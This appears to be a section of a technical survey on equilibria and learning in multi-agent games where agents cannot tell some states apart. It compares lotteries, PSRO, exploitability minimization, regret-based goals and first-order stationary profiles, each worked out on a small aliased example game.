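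This also works in many games besides the aliased one. Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952 that a game with compact strategy spaces and continuous payoffs has an equilibrium in lotteries. Every restricted policy space is compact by definition, so it doesn't need to be convex for such an equilibrium to exist. But the lottery must be able to include randomized policies. For example, the absentminded driver earns at most 1 from a lottery over deterministic policies, but 4/3 by randomizing afresh at each exit.

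Another way to understand the lottery is to think of a forgetful player as a team. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a forgetful player as equivalent to a team whose members share payoffs but cannot communicate during play. In the penalty shoot-out, one team member makes the first choice and another makes the second without knowing the first. A lottery corresponds to a plan that they agree on beforehand. Carminati and colleagues convert such games into equivalent ones in which nobody forgets anything, though these can be exponentially larger. They assume that players always know how many moves have been made, but the aliased Column does not know this.

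The obvious objection is that a lottery gives Column a memory, because after drawing "always L", Column must remember the result for as long as it plays.

This memory is very limited, though. Column makes the draw before play and never updates it, so the draw holds no information about the game, and Column still cannot tell sL from sR. The designer can even keep the draw outside the agent by training two policies and loading one of them before each run.

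How long the draw lasts is a more serious problem. If Row keeps learning during a run, it will discover that Column always plays L, switch to D and stop losing. The value of 1/2 holds only if Row must commit to its policy before the draw, or if Column redraws before Row can learn the result. In a single endless run, a lottery does not give two learners a stable pair of policies to converge to.

### Populations of policies

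Some training methods draw a new policy for every game as a matter of course. H. Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced one, double oracle, in 2003, and Marc Lanctot and colleagues generalized it in 2017 as policy-space response oracles (PSRO). As *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, PSRO keeps a population of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

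1. Estimate the payoff of every policy in the population against every opposing policy.
2. Treat the resulting table as a matrix game and solve it, for instance for a Nash equilibrium. The solution is a lottery over each population.
3. Train a new policy for each player as a best reply to the opponents' lottery.
4. Add the new policies to the populations.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) applies the method to stochastic games, where whole policies replace single actions in the table.

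The aliased game takes two rounds. Suppose Row's population starts with "always U" and Column's with "always L". Row's best reply is "always D", and once Row has it, solving the table puts all of Row's weight on it. Column's best reply to that is "always R". The table is then matching pennies, with payments of 1 where the sides match and 0 where they don't, and its solution is an even lottery for each player. Row's payoff is linear in p, so Row's lottery is equivalent to playing p = 1/2. Neither player has a reply that improves on 1/2, so the process stops.

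Larger games need many more policies. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) points out that the population grows throughout training. Each addition requires a new best reply, which can take a limited agent a lot of computation. To choose better additions, *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) computes best replies to a varied set of lotteries, instead of just the current solution, and then selects among them. A unique best reply stays best when the lottery changes slightly, so widely spaced lotteries are more likely to produce different replies.

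### One large network instead of a population

Many designers train a single neural network for each player. Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues (2021), in *A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games*, ask why this often works when nothing guarantees an equilibrium. They answer that payoffs may depend simply on what the networks represent, even if they depend on the networks' weights in a complicated way. For example, if each network turns random noise into an action, the expected payoff is linear in each network's distribution of actions.

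The proof has three stages. First, a standard minimax theorem shows that mixtures of networks have an exact equilibrium. Second, a mixture can come within ε of that equilibrium with a number of networks that grows roughly as 1/ε². Third, one wide network can imitate this mixture by using part of its noise input to select which of the smaller networks to run. The width it needs grows in proportion to the number of networks in the mixture.

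The theorem concludes that some pair of networks with p parameters each is almost unbeatable by smaller ones. No opponent with p_ε parameters can beat either of them by more than ε, apart from a small error that shrinks as the networks' weights are allowed to grow. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, p_ε is proportional to ε√p, so halving ε requires about four times as many parameters for protection against opponents of the same size. The guarantee does not extend to opponents as large as the networks themselves, so this is weaker than a restricted equilibrium. The proof also assumes that

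- the payoff is linear in what each network represents;
- the payoff changes at a bounded rate (it is Lipschitz);
- networks that generate distributions use a common type of unit, the ReLU, and take a single number as their noise input.

Gidel and colleagues tested the idea on a continuous version of Colonel Blotto with three battlefields and equal armies. Each player was a network with four hidden layers of 16 units and 16 noise inputs, which is more than the theorem covers. Over 40 runs, the amount a best reply could win from the network fell during training. The network learned to avoid both even divisions of its army and all-out attacks on one battlefield, which are easy to exploit. Such networks are still in use. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* uses reinforcement learning to train what it calls randomized policy networks, which turn noise into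 an action.

Whether the theorem helps in the aliased game depends on when the network receives its noise. If it receives one number before play, it can play L throughout when the number is below 1/2 and R throughout otherwise. This is the lottery again, and it requires the network to remember the number. If it receives new noise at every step, it can only play L with some fixed probability q. Column's payoff is then quadratic in q, so the linearity assumption fails. Adding parameters would not help, because no network can distinguish sL from sR if its inputs are the same in both. The theorem is therefore much less relevant to agents limited by what they can observe than to agents limited by the size of their networks.

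### The least exploitable profile

A designer who rules out lotteries can still look for the profile that is closest to an equilibrium. The usual measure is exploitability, based on how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply. Some researchers add up the gains, and others take the largest. (*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* uses the average of the two players' gains, which is half the sum.)

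In the aliased game, the summed gain consists of one term that depends only on p and another that depends only on q. The summed gain is smallest, at 1/4, when p = q = 1/2.

To minimize the larger gain instead, keep p = 1/2 and take q between 1/2 and 1. Column's gain is then q(1 − q), which falls as q rises, and Row's is q − 1/2, which increases. The larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

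q − q² = q − 1/2, so q² = 1/2 and q = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707.

Each player could then gain (√2 − 1)/2, or about 0.207. By symmetry, q ≈ 0.293 gives the same gain, and no other value of p allows a smaller one.

| Profile | Payment per trip | Column's gain | Row's gain | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2, q = 1/2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| p = 1/2, q ≈ 0.707 | 0.293 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.414 | 0.207 |

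So the two measures select different profiles. This cannot happen when an equilibrium exists, because both measures are then zero at the equilibria and nowhere else. Ganzfried (2026) relies on this fact in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. His algorithm minimizes the summed gain, which is smoother and easier to reduce in small steps, and he uses the largest gain to judge the result. In three-player poker with a five-card deck, 20,000 steps of the algorithm reduced the largest gain to 0.0016. Minimizing the largest gain directly reduced it only to 0.0236.

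Older methods did better than Ganzfried's on a six-card deck. The best results came from starting with fictitious play, in which each player replies to the others' average past play, and then switching to his method, which brought the largest gain well below 0.0001. His method assumes that players forget nothing, and he leaves forgetful players to future work. In the aliased game, minimizing the sum would lead to p = q = 1/2, where the largest gain is 0.25, although 0.207 is achievable.

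Exploitability has been a training target for some years. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) trains a policy by repeatedly computing a best reply to it and adjusting the policy to do better against that reply. *ApproxED* (2023) replaces exact best replies with learned ones, for games with continuous actions. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) combines exploitability with penalties for collusion and for harm to third parties, because an equilibrium, such as a cartel, can still be a bad outcome.

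In a two-player zero-sum game, minimizing the summed gain means that each player adopts the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. Neither needs to know what the other is doing, and the goal makes sense whether or not an equilibrium exists. But in the aliased game this leaves Column at q = 1/2, its worst possible reply to p = 1/2. A designer who controls both players can set these policies and stop the learning, but if Column keeps trying to raise its own payoff, it will move away from q = 1/2.

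## Low regret as the goal

An agent that never settles on a policy can still do well. Regret measures how well by comparing what the agent earned over a whole run of play with what one fixed policy would have earned in its place. Aiming for low regret requires neither an equilibrium nor policies that converge.

### External regret in the aliased game

Suppose that play consists of T episodes, each of them a trip from s₀ and back, and that in episode t Row plays pₜ and Column plays qₜ. Column's external regret is

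max over q of Σ g(pₜ, q) − Σ g(pₜ, qₜ).

The first sum is what Column would have earned by playing a single q against the same sequence of Row's policies. This q must come from Column's own restricted policy space, so Column's regret doesn't count what only a player who could tell the states apart could have done. Row's regret is its total loss minus the smallest total loss it would have had with a single p. A learner has vanishing regret if its average regret per episode falls to zero as T grows, whatever the other players do.

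The first sum, like g, is largest at one of the ends, so the best fixed policy is either always playing L or always playing R. Always playing L would have earned Σpₜ, and always playing R would have earned T − Σpₜ. These add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2. A Column with vanishing regret must therefore earn an average of about 1/2 or more, which is twice the most that a memoryless policy can guarantee.

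Column cannot achieve this with a deterministic rule. If a rule computes qₜ from past play, a Row that knows the rule can work out qₜ in advance and reply as follows:

- If qₜ is at least 1/2, Row plays p = 0, and Column earns (1 − qₜ)², which is at most 1/4.
- If qₜ is below 1/2, Row plays p = 1, and Column earns qₜ², which is below 1/4.

After T episodes Column has earned at most T/4, while one of the corners would have earned at least T/2. Column's regret is therefore at least T/4, and its average regret per episode never falls below 1/4. This bound is tight, because a Column that alternates between q = 0.5 and q = 0.499 earns almost 1/4 per episode against this Row and has a regret of almost T/4.

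This is an instance of a general result. Suggala and Netrapalli (2019) show in *Online Non-Convex Learning* that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee vanishing regret when losses are non-convex functions of the learner's choice, as Column's loss, −g, is in q. Row doesn't have this difficulty because its loss is linear in p and therefore convex, and Zinkevich (2003) showed that small gradient steps give vanishing regret when losses are convex.

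### Drawing a corner each episode

Column can avoid the T/4 bound by drawing "always L" or "always R" at random before each episode. In one method, follow the perturbed leader, Column adds up what each policy would have earned so far, adds random noise, and plays the policy with the highest total. Row cannot predict the noise even if it knows the rule. Suggala and Netrapalli prove that the average regret of this method falls in proportion to 1/√T if the learner can find the best policy against past play plus noise. That search is difficult in general, but in the aliased game Column only has to compare two totals.

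If both players have vanishing regret, their average payoff tends to 1/2:

1. Column's average is at least 1/2 minus its average regret, because one corner would have earned 1/2 or more.
2. Always playing U would have cost Row qₜ² in episode t, and always playing D would have cost (1 − qₜ)². The two costs add up to at most 1, so one of them averages 1/2 or less. Row's average payment is therefore at most 1/2 plus its average regret.

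The same inequalities force Row's average p towards 1/2. They also force Column towards q = 0 and q = 1 in equal shares, because q² + (1 − q)² is close to 1 only when q is close to 0 or 1. The averages therefore approach the equilibrium in lotteries. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) traces the general result to Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who showed in 1999 that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game have vanishing regret, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

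The policies themselves need not settle. In the cycle of best replies through the four corners, Row plays U half the time, Column plays L half the time and the payment averages 1/2, so neither could have done better with any fixed policy. Both have zero regret while changing policy forever. (Column would still be unwise to follow the cycle as a rule, since a Row that anticipated it could hold Column to nothing.)

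Each draw has to last for a whole episode, but an aliased Column doesn't recognise s₀, so something outside it must signal that a new episode has begun. A designer can provide this signal by restarting the agent for each episode. In one endless run, Column would have to count its own steps, which is a form of memory.

### The equilibrium behind low regret

In games with more than two players, or without opposed interests, low regret leads to a weaker kind of equilibrium called a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution over play from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed alternative. It is as if a mediator drew a joint policy and each agent had to decide whether to obey before hearing its part.

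Low regret for every agent produces such a distribution almost by definition. If the mediator picks one joint policy at random from the record of all T episodes, agent i's average regret is exactly what it would gain by committing to its best fixed policy instead. So if no agent's average regret exceeds ε, the record is an ε-coarse correlated equilibrium. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) calls this a standard result. It carries over to restricted policy spaces because they are compact and payoffs change continuously with the policies, so the records approach exact coarse correlated equilibria as regret vanishes.

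Coarse correlated equilibria always exist when the agents can use lotteries over policies. Glicksberg's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which each agent draws its policy independently, and every such equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium. Without lotteries, the aliased game has no coarse correlated equilibrium, because one that put all its weight on a single pair of policies would be a restricted equilibrium, which this game lacks.

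### When opponents react

External regret holds the opponents' play fixed, but opponents who learn would have played differently against a different policy. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the usual comparison describes a situation that could never occur, in which the opponent reacts to the agent's actual actions while the agent secretly plays different ones.

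An alternative to standard regret is policy regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by playing the best fixed alternative from the start, with the opponents reacting to that play. The two measures are equal when the opponents are oblivious, meaning that their play does not depend on what the agent does.

They can differ greatly when the opponents do react. Suppose that in each episode Row plays the best reply to the policy Column used in the previous one, and plays D if Column used q = 1/2. Whatever fixed q Column chooses, Row will soon be playing the best reply to it, so the best fixed policy is q = 1/2, which earns 1/4. Leaving out the first episode, the averages per episode are:

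| Column's behaviour | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always L | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| q = 1/2 in every episode | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| A fair draw between the corners each episode | 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 |
| Always L and always R in alternate episodes | 1 | −1/2 | −3/4 |

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. The second line of the table shows that it does not against this Row. Both measures use only fixed policies for comparison, but the best behaviour here is to keep switching, and the last line shows how much they can miss as a result.

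No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that responds only to the agent's first action. If that action is y, the agent suffers the maximum loss in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it suffers no loss. An agent that starts with y has no external regret, since every action in the later rounds is equally bad, but its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. They also warn that an algorithm can keep its external regret low by provoking such a response, which makes all the alternatives look just as bad.

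If the opponent remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, the agent can keep policy regret low by holding each choice for a batch of rounds and learning only from the batch's average result. Most of that average then reflects how the opponent reacts to the choice. With suitable batch lengths, an algorithm whose external regret grows like √T has policy regret that grows like T^(2/3).

Against the Row in the table, however, batches lower Column's earnings. Column earns almost nothing by holding a corner for a long batch and 1/4 by holding q = 1/2, so a learner choosing among the two corners and q = 1/2 will come to favour q = 1/2. A learner with low external regret would have earned at least 1/2. Policy regret better measures how an opponent would respond to a commitment, but a player in the aliased game does better not to commit.

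### Regret one state at a time

Regret against whole policies is also hard to measure in a long stochastic game. Another policy would have led play through other states, and the other agents would have learned from different experience, so the record of play doesn't show what would have happened. Keeping this regret low is, in general, computationally hard too. Results are better when all agents run the same specially designed algorithm. Yorulmaz and Basar (2025) reduce the remaining error to the order of log T/T in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*.

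D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead ask what ordinary decentralized learners achieve. They replace the comparison between whole policies with a comparison between actions in one state at a time. Let Πₜ be the joint policy at step t. For a visit to state s, the advantage of action a is

(value of choosing a now, with everyone following Πₜ afterwards) − (value of following Πₜ throughout).

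The adaptive Markov coarse regret is a sum over agents and states, divided by the number of steps. The term for each agent and state is the largest total advantage that any single action has over all visits to that state, or zero if that total is negative. This regret accounts for how an action affects later states, but calculating it doesn't require guessing how the other agents would have learned in a different history.

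The corresponding equilibrium is the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a joint policy from a lottery, then draws a state according to how often that joint policy visits each state. The agents see the state but not the joint policy. The mediator will recommend an action to each agent from the joint policy, but before hearing it, each agent must either agree to follow it or commit to a fixed action. From the next step on, everyone follows the joint policy. In equilibrium, no agent gains by committing to a fixed action in any state that occurs. With one state, this is an ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium, and if the lottery contains only one joint policy and every state occurs, it is an equilibrium in memoryless policies.

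In one of their examples, two firms decide whether to invest in a shared resource in poor condition. Each prefers to invest only if the other probably won't. In equilibria in memoryless policies, either one firm invests and the other doesn't, or each invests half the time. The new concept also allows a fair lottery between two joint policies. In each policy, a different firm invests with probability 2/3 and the other never invests. Each firm then invests a third of the time on average, and neither gains by committing in advance.

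The central result is that two familiar tasks are enough. One is external regret minimization in each state, treating estimated long-term values as the payoffs of the actions. The other is policy evaluation, or estimating those values accurately for the current joint policy. With N agents, the adaptive regret differs from the average statewise regret by at most

2N × (average evaluation error).

If the statewise regret and the evaluation error both go to zero, so does the adaptive regret. If the policies also change slowly on average or stay fixed within each episode, the record of states and policies approaches the set of Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibria.

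D'Andrea and Light prove that two algorithms accomplish both tasks:

- In their actor–critic method, each agent learns from one continuous run. A critic updates a table of values after every step, while a separate low-regret learner in each state adjusts the action probabilities more slowly. Each agent must see the others' actions, but not their policies or rewards. The regret falls at least as fast as T^(−r) for any r below 1/[2N(d + 1) + 4], where d is the number of steps needed to get between the two states that are furthest apart.
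- Projected REINFORCE is a policy-gradient method that keeps policies fixed during an episode. After the episode, each agent makes the actions it took more likely in proportion to the total reward, using only its own rewards. The expected regret after E episodes is at most of the order of E^(−1/3).

These are upper bounds, and the first shrinks very slowly. In the version of the aliased game where both players see the state, N = 2 and d = 2, so r must be below 1/16. Halving the bound would then take more than 65,536 (2¹⁶) times as many steps. Halving the bound for projected REINFORCE takes eight times as many episodes.

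The converse has also been proved. For every equilibrium of this kind, some learners that perform both tasks converge to it. The equilibrium concept therefore describes what the two tasks guarantee, and narrowing it would require further assumptions about the learners.

### Where aliasing breaks the reduction

D'Andrea and Light assume that every agent sees the state and can choose its action probabilities separately in each state. They leave function approximation, including neural networks, to future work. The theorem still covers agents with broken actuators or a fixed amount of exploration, because it applies to their implicit games. It does not cover aliased agents, but one might try to adapt it to them in two ways.

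One option is to keep the true states in the comparison. Suppose Row plays p = 1/2 and Column draws a corner each episode. Row loses 1/2 on average per visit to sL but would have lost nothing by always choosing D there, so its regret in sL is 1/2 per visit. Row cannot avoid this regret, because playing D in sL means playing D in sR as well, where it loses 1 against a Column that always plays R. Row is therefore being compared with a policy it cannot follow.

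The other way is to treat all the states that an agent confuses as one and measure regret there. For Column, this means adding up the advantage of L over R across its two decisions in an episode, which comes to

2(p + q − 1).

This is also the slope of g with respect to q. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues explain why in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026). If a forgetful player works out the effect of changing its action on just one visit, and adds up these effects over all the visits it cannot tell apart, the total is the gradient of its payoff.

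At p = q = 1/2 the sum is zero. Choosing L for certain would gain Column 1/4 in sL and lose it 1/4 in sR, and Column reaches the two states equally often. In s₀ the choice makes no difference, because Column will randomize again afterwards. A learner that measures pooled regret therefore finds nothing to improve, although it earns 1/4 per episode and would earn 1/2 at a corner. Its external regret after T episodes is T/4.

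Row doesn't have this problem because its payoff is linear in p, which makes its pooled regret and external regret the same. The reduction fails for Column because Column uses the same probability twice in an episode and benefits from going to one extreme only when both decisions change together.

### Regret and forgetting in card and dice games

Poker researchers had already faced a similar difficulty. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the method behind many strong poker programs, also divides a game into small decisions. It places a separate low-regret learner at each information set, a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart. If players forget nothing, a player's total regret is at most the sum of the regrets at its information sets, so keeping regret low at each one keeps the total low.

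*No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) shows that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) still achieves vanishing regret in some games where players forget information. The result covers "well-formed" games, in which any two situations that a player confuses must meet several conditions. Payoffs and chance probabilities must be proportional between the two situations, the opponents must be unable to tell them apart, and the player must have the same later observations and choices in both.

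The main example is a poker game with two private dice rolls, in which players forget the first roll and remember only the sum. A 1 followed by a 5 is strategically the same as a 4 followed by a 2, so forgetting the first roll reduces the memory use of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) by 67% without increasing regret. If the payoffs in situations that players can no longer tell apart match only approximately, the bound on average regret includes an extra term that is proportional to the mismatch and does not shrink with more play.

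In experiments, CFR often did reasonably well outside these classes. In the dice game Bluff, players who remembered only the last eight bids needed 85% less memory, and their regret after millions of iterations was only slightly higher. But in a version of noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's moves, regret stopped falling towards zero when players forgot too much about the order of events.

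CFR can also get stuck. Lanctot and colleagues construct a game in which the policies stop changing after the second iteration while one player's average regret stays constant. The penalty shoot-out is a simpler example. CFR starts with every player choosing at random. When the others play this way, changing only one of the shooter's two choices, or only the goalkeeper's choice, doesn't affect the chance of a goal. No local learner has any regret, so exact CFR never changes the policies, although committing to one side would double the shooter's chance of scoring.

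Lanctot's results exclude players who meet the same information set twice in one game, as the aliased Column does. Later work covers such players but has a weaker goal than low external regret. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that regret matching+, a variant of the learning rule that CFR uses at each information set, leads a single forgetful agent to points where the gradient offers no improvement. Tewolde and colleagues tested methods of this type on 61 single-agent problems with up to tens of millions of decision-tree nodes. Regret matching+ matched the best value found by any method in 70.5% of the problems, compared with 44.3% for gradient descent. But they also construct a problem in which both kinds of method end up arbitrarily far below the best policy, so regret matching+ may not give a forgetful agent low external regret.

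### Is low regret too easy?

An agent with few policies to choose from has little to regret, and one that can only play L has no regret however much it loses. In the lottery equilibrium of the aliased game, Row has no regret but loses 1/2 per episode, while a Row that could see the state would lose nothing. Regret within a restricted policy space measures how well an agent uses the abilities it has, so a designer can't use it to compare one limitation with another.

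Low regret is harder to achieve when the agent is compared with a broader set of alternatives. Lanctot and colleagues bound regret in the full game, where the alternatives include strategies that remember everything. Arora and colleagues extend their batching method to switching regret, which compares the agent with sequences of actions that change a limited number of times. Some comparisons are too broad for a limited agent to achieve low regret at all. An aliased Row, for example, will always have regret against a Row that sees the state, unless Column plays badly. It seems sensible to use the restricted comparison to judge the learning, and the broader one to judge whether the limitation loses the agent too much reward.

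Another objection is that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same side and nothing otherwise. Each may also throw away 0.1, which is always worse than choosing the same side and keeping it. A mediator has both choose left half the time and both choose right the other half, throwing away 0.1 every time, so each earns 0.9. A player who instead commits in advance to one side and keeps the 0.1 matches the other only half the time and earns 0.5. Neither player gains by committing, so the mediator's plan is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

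Learning can lead to such outcomes. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) construct learners with vanishing external regret that converge to playing only strictly dominated actions. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game such as the aliased game, where each player's average play must approach a lottery with the highest possible guarantee. Such a lottery cannot include a strictly dominated policy, because replacing that policy with one that dominates it would raise the guarantee.

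For other games, a stronger measure called swap regret removes the problem. It compares what an agent earned with what it would have earned under any rule of the form "whenever you played a, play b instead". In the example, a player could replace "left, throwing away 0.1" with "left", do the same on the right, and gain 0.1 each time. When all agents have vanishing swap regret, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating after hearing its recommended action. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (2026) proves that a correlated equilibrium never recommends an action that another single action strictly dominates. A coarse correlated equilibrium guarantees only that agents play a dominant action if they have one.

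Approximation weakens this guarantee. *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) describes games in which an approximate correlated equilibrium always uses actions that repeated elimination of dominated actions would remove, unless the approximation error is exponentially small.

It may also be enough to use ordinary learning algorithms. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) studies mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose past average payoff is clearly worse than another's. Multiplicative weights, a standard low-regret method, is mean-based. The paper links these learners to coarse correlated equilibria in which nobody plays an action that is even weakly dominated against the actions the other player uses. In the example, throwing money away would earn 0.1 less in every round than not doing so, so a mean-based learner would soon stop doing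 it.

Low regret by any of these measures does not make play settle down. Piliouras and colleagues show that learners can reduce swap regret at the best possible rate while their policies move chaotically, even in very small matrix games.

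## First-order stationarity as the goal

A designer who wants the policies to settle can weaken the condition they must meet. In a restricted equilibrium, no agent gains from any change of policy it could make, however large. Most learning agents never check large changes. An agent that trains a neural network measures how its payoff responds to tiny changes in the weights, moves them slightly in the best direction and measures again. It stops when no small change helps, even if a large one would.

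The matching goal is a first-order stationary profile, at which no agent can raise its payoff, to first order, by a small feasible change of its own policy. Write uᵢ(π) for agent i's payoff and ∇ᵢuᵢ(π) for its slope in agent i's own policy. The profile π is first-order stationary if

∇ᵢuᵢ(π) · (πᵢ′ − πᵢ) ≤ 0

for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′ that it could play. Recent papers call this a first-order Nash equilibrium. An agent whose policy lies inside its restricted policy space must have a slope of zero in every direction. At the edge of the space, a slope may remain if it points outwards.

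### Why a stationary profile exists

First-order stationary profiles exist whenever the restricted policy spaces are convex and compact and the slopes change continuously with the policies. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, prove this for a single learner, and Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, use the same argument for games:

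1. From any profile π, let every agent take a small step up its own slope. If the step leaves the agent's policy space, move the agent to the nearest policy inside it.
2. This rule is a continuous map from the set of joint policies to itself. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a map on a convex, compact set leaves some point where it is.
3. At that point, each agent either has no slope to climb or has one that leads straight out of its space. The profile is therefore first-order stationary.

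The argument does not use best replies, so it holds even though Column's best replies in the aliased game do not form a convex set. Aliased agents always have a first-order stationary profile, even if they have no restricted equilibrium.

When a neural network's policies do not form a convex set, a designer can apply the argument to the weights instead, if each weight has a limited range. Which policies are stationary then depends on how the weights encode them. Suppose Column has one weight θ between −1 and 1 that sets q = (1 + θ³)/2. At θ = 0 the slope of q in θ is zero, so Column is stationary at q = 1/2 whatever Row does. If Column adjusts q directly, q = 1/2 is stationary only against p = 1/2. Restricted equilibria do not depend on the encoding in this way.

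### When stationary profiles are equilibria

If an agent's payoff is concave in its own policy, a policy that no small change improves is a best reply. Payoffs in stochastic games are generally not concave, even for a single unlimited agent, but a property called gradient domination can give the same guarantee.

Barakat and colleagues prove gradient domination for a broad class of games. It includes ordinary stochastic games and convex Markov games, in which an agent's payoff can be any concave function of how often it takes each action in each state. This covers agents that try to explore evenly or to imitate an expert. For every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′,

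uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ≤ C × (agent i's largest first-order gain at π),

where π₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies. If the first-order gain is zero, no change of any size helps, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The constant C measures how much more often a best reply would visit some state than the current policy does. It is at most 1/((1 − γ)ρ), where ρ is the smallest starting probability of any state. With γ = 0.9 and three equally likely starting states, C is at most 30, so a profile where no first-order gain exceeds 0.001 is within 0.03 of a Nash equilibrium.

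In an ordinary stochastic game, the reason is fairly simple. If some other policy does better, then in at least one state some action must be worth more than the agent's current mixture, assuming the agent returns to its current policy afterwards. If the agent makes that action more likely in that state alone, its payoff rises at a rate proportional to the action's advantage and to how often play visits the state. The theorem assumes that play reaches every state under every policy, because an improvement in an unvisited state would not affect the slope of the payoff.

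The result also gives a new proof of Fink's theorem, using Brouwer's theorem instead of Kakutani's. The result does not guarantee that learners reach the equilibrium, since plain gradient play can circle it forever, as in matching pennies. *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2025) proves that two independent policy-gradient learners reach an approximate equilibrium if they take turns updating and a quadratic penalty on visit frequencies stabilizes learning.

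Shared parameters break gradient domination because the agent can no longer change one state's probabilities alone. At p = q = 1/2 in the aliased game, a Column that saw the state could improve by playing L more often in sL and less often in sR. An aliased Column has to change both probabilities together, so the gain in one state cancels the loss in the other, as it did for pooled regret. The slope of its payoff is therefore zero, although it could double that payoff by always playing L or never playing it. The same cancellation can happen whenever one weight of a network affects many states.

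### Stationary profiles in the aliased game

The slopes of g = pq² + (1 − p)(1 − q)² are

- 2(p + q − 1) in q, which Column climbs;
- 2q − 1 in p, which Row descends.

Both slopes are zero only at p = q = 1/2. The other candidates are on the edges. If q is below 1/2, Row gains by raising p until it reaches 1. Column's slope is then 2q, which is positive unless q = 0, so the only candidate with q below 1/2 is (p, q) = (1, 0). By symmetry, the only candidate with q above 1/2 is (0, 1).

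| Profile (p, q) | Column's payoff now | Column's payoff as q varies | Column's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1/4 | 1/4 + (q − 1/2)² | 1/2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | q² | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (1 − q)² | 1 |

Row plays a best reply in all three profiles. Column plays its worst possible reply in each, because it is at the bottom of its parabola. It still passes a first-order test because the parabola is flat there.

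The two corner profiles stop being stationary if play has a small probability ε of moving from s₀ to the wrong state. If Row always plays U and Column always plays R, play will then sometimes reach sL, where Column could earn 1 by playing L once. Column's slope at (1, 0) becomes ε instead of zero, so Column would start to raise q. The profile (1/2, 1/2) remains stationary.

An obvious fix is to require a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy slightly. This rules out the bottoms of parabolas, but the aliased game has no local Nash equilibrium. The second derivative of g in q is 2 everywhere, so Column can gain from any of the three profiles by moving slightly in one direction or the other. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (Kosohorská, Kroupa and Votroubek, 2026) cites the possible absence of local Nash equilibria, even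 in zero-sum games, as a reason to aim for first-order ones.

### Where gradient play goes

A stationary profile would still be a natural goal if gradient learners ended up there. Let x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2, and suppose that both players follow their slopes in very small steps at the same learning rate. Then

dx/dt = −2y and dy/dt = 2x + 2y.

The eigenvalues of this system are 1 ± i√3. The imaginary part makes play circle the centre, and the positive real part makes it spiral outwards, with the distance growing about 38-fold per turn. In matching pennies the real part is zero, so the players circle at a constant distance. The difference comes from the term 2y in Column's equation, which is due to the curvature of Column's payoff. Changing the learning rates to other constants does not help, because the real parts stay positive.

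Once play reaches the edge of the square, the result depends on the slips. Without them, play follows the edges to (1, 0) or (0, 1) and stops. Unless play starts exactly at the centre, Column ends up earning nothing.

With slips, play cannot stay at those corners, but it leaves them slowly because Column's slope there is only ε. It then circles the edges of the square forever. If 1% of moves from s₀ go wrong, Column averages about 0.17 per trip on this circuit, less than the 1/4 Column could guarantee by playing q = 1/2 and ignoring its slope.

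### Stationarity and forgetful players

Researchers on imperfect recall reached the same solution concept from a different direction. In their multiselves approach, a player at one decision point treats its own behaviour at other decision points as given, as if other people were making those choices. This is ambiguous for an absentminded player such as Column. Tewolde and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, compare two ways of resolving the ambiguity:

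- Under causal decision theory, a player considers changing its action on the current visit only, and assumes that it follows its old policy on every other visit.
- Under evidential decision theory, the player takes its present choice as evidence of what it does on all the visits it cannot tell apart, and so considers changing them all together.

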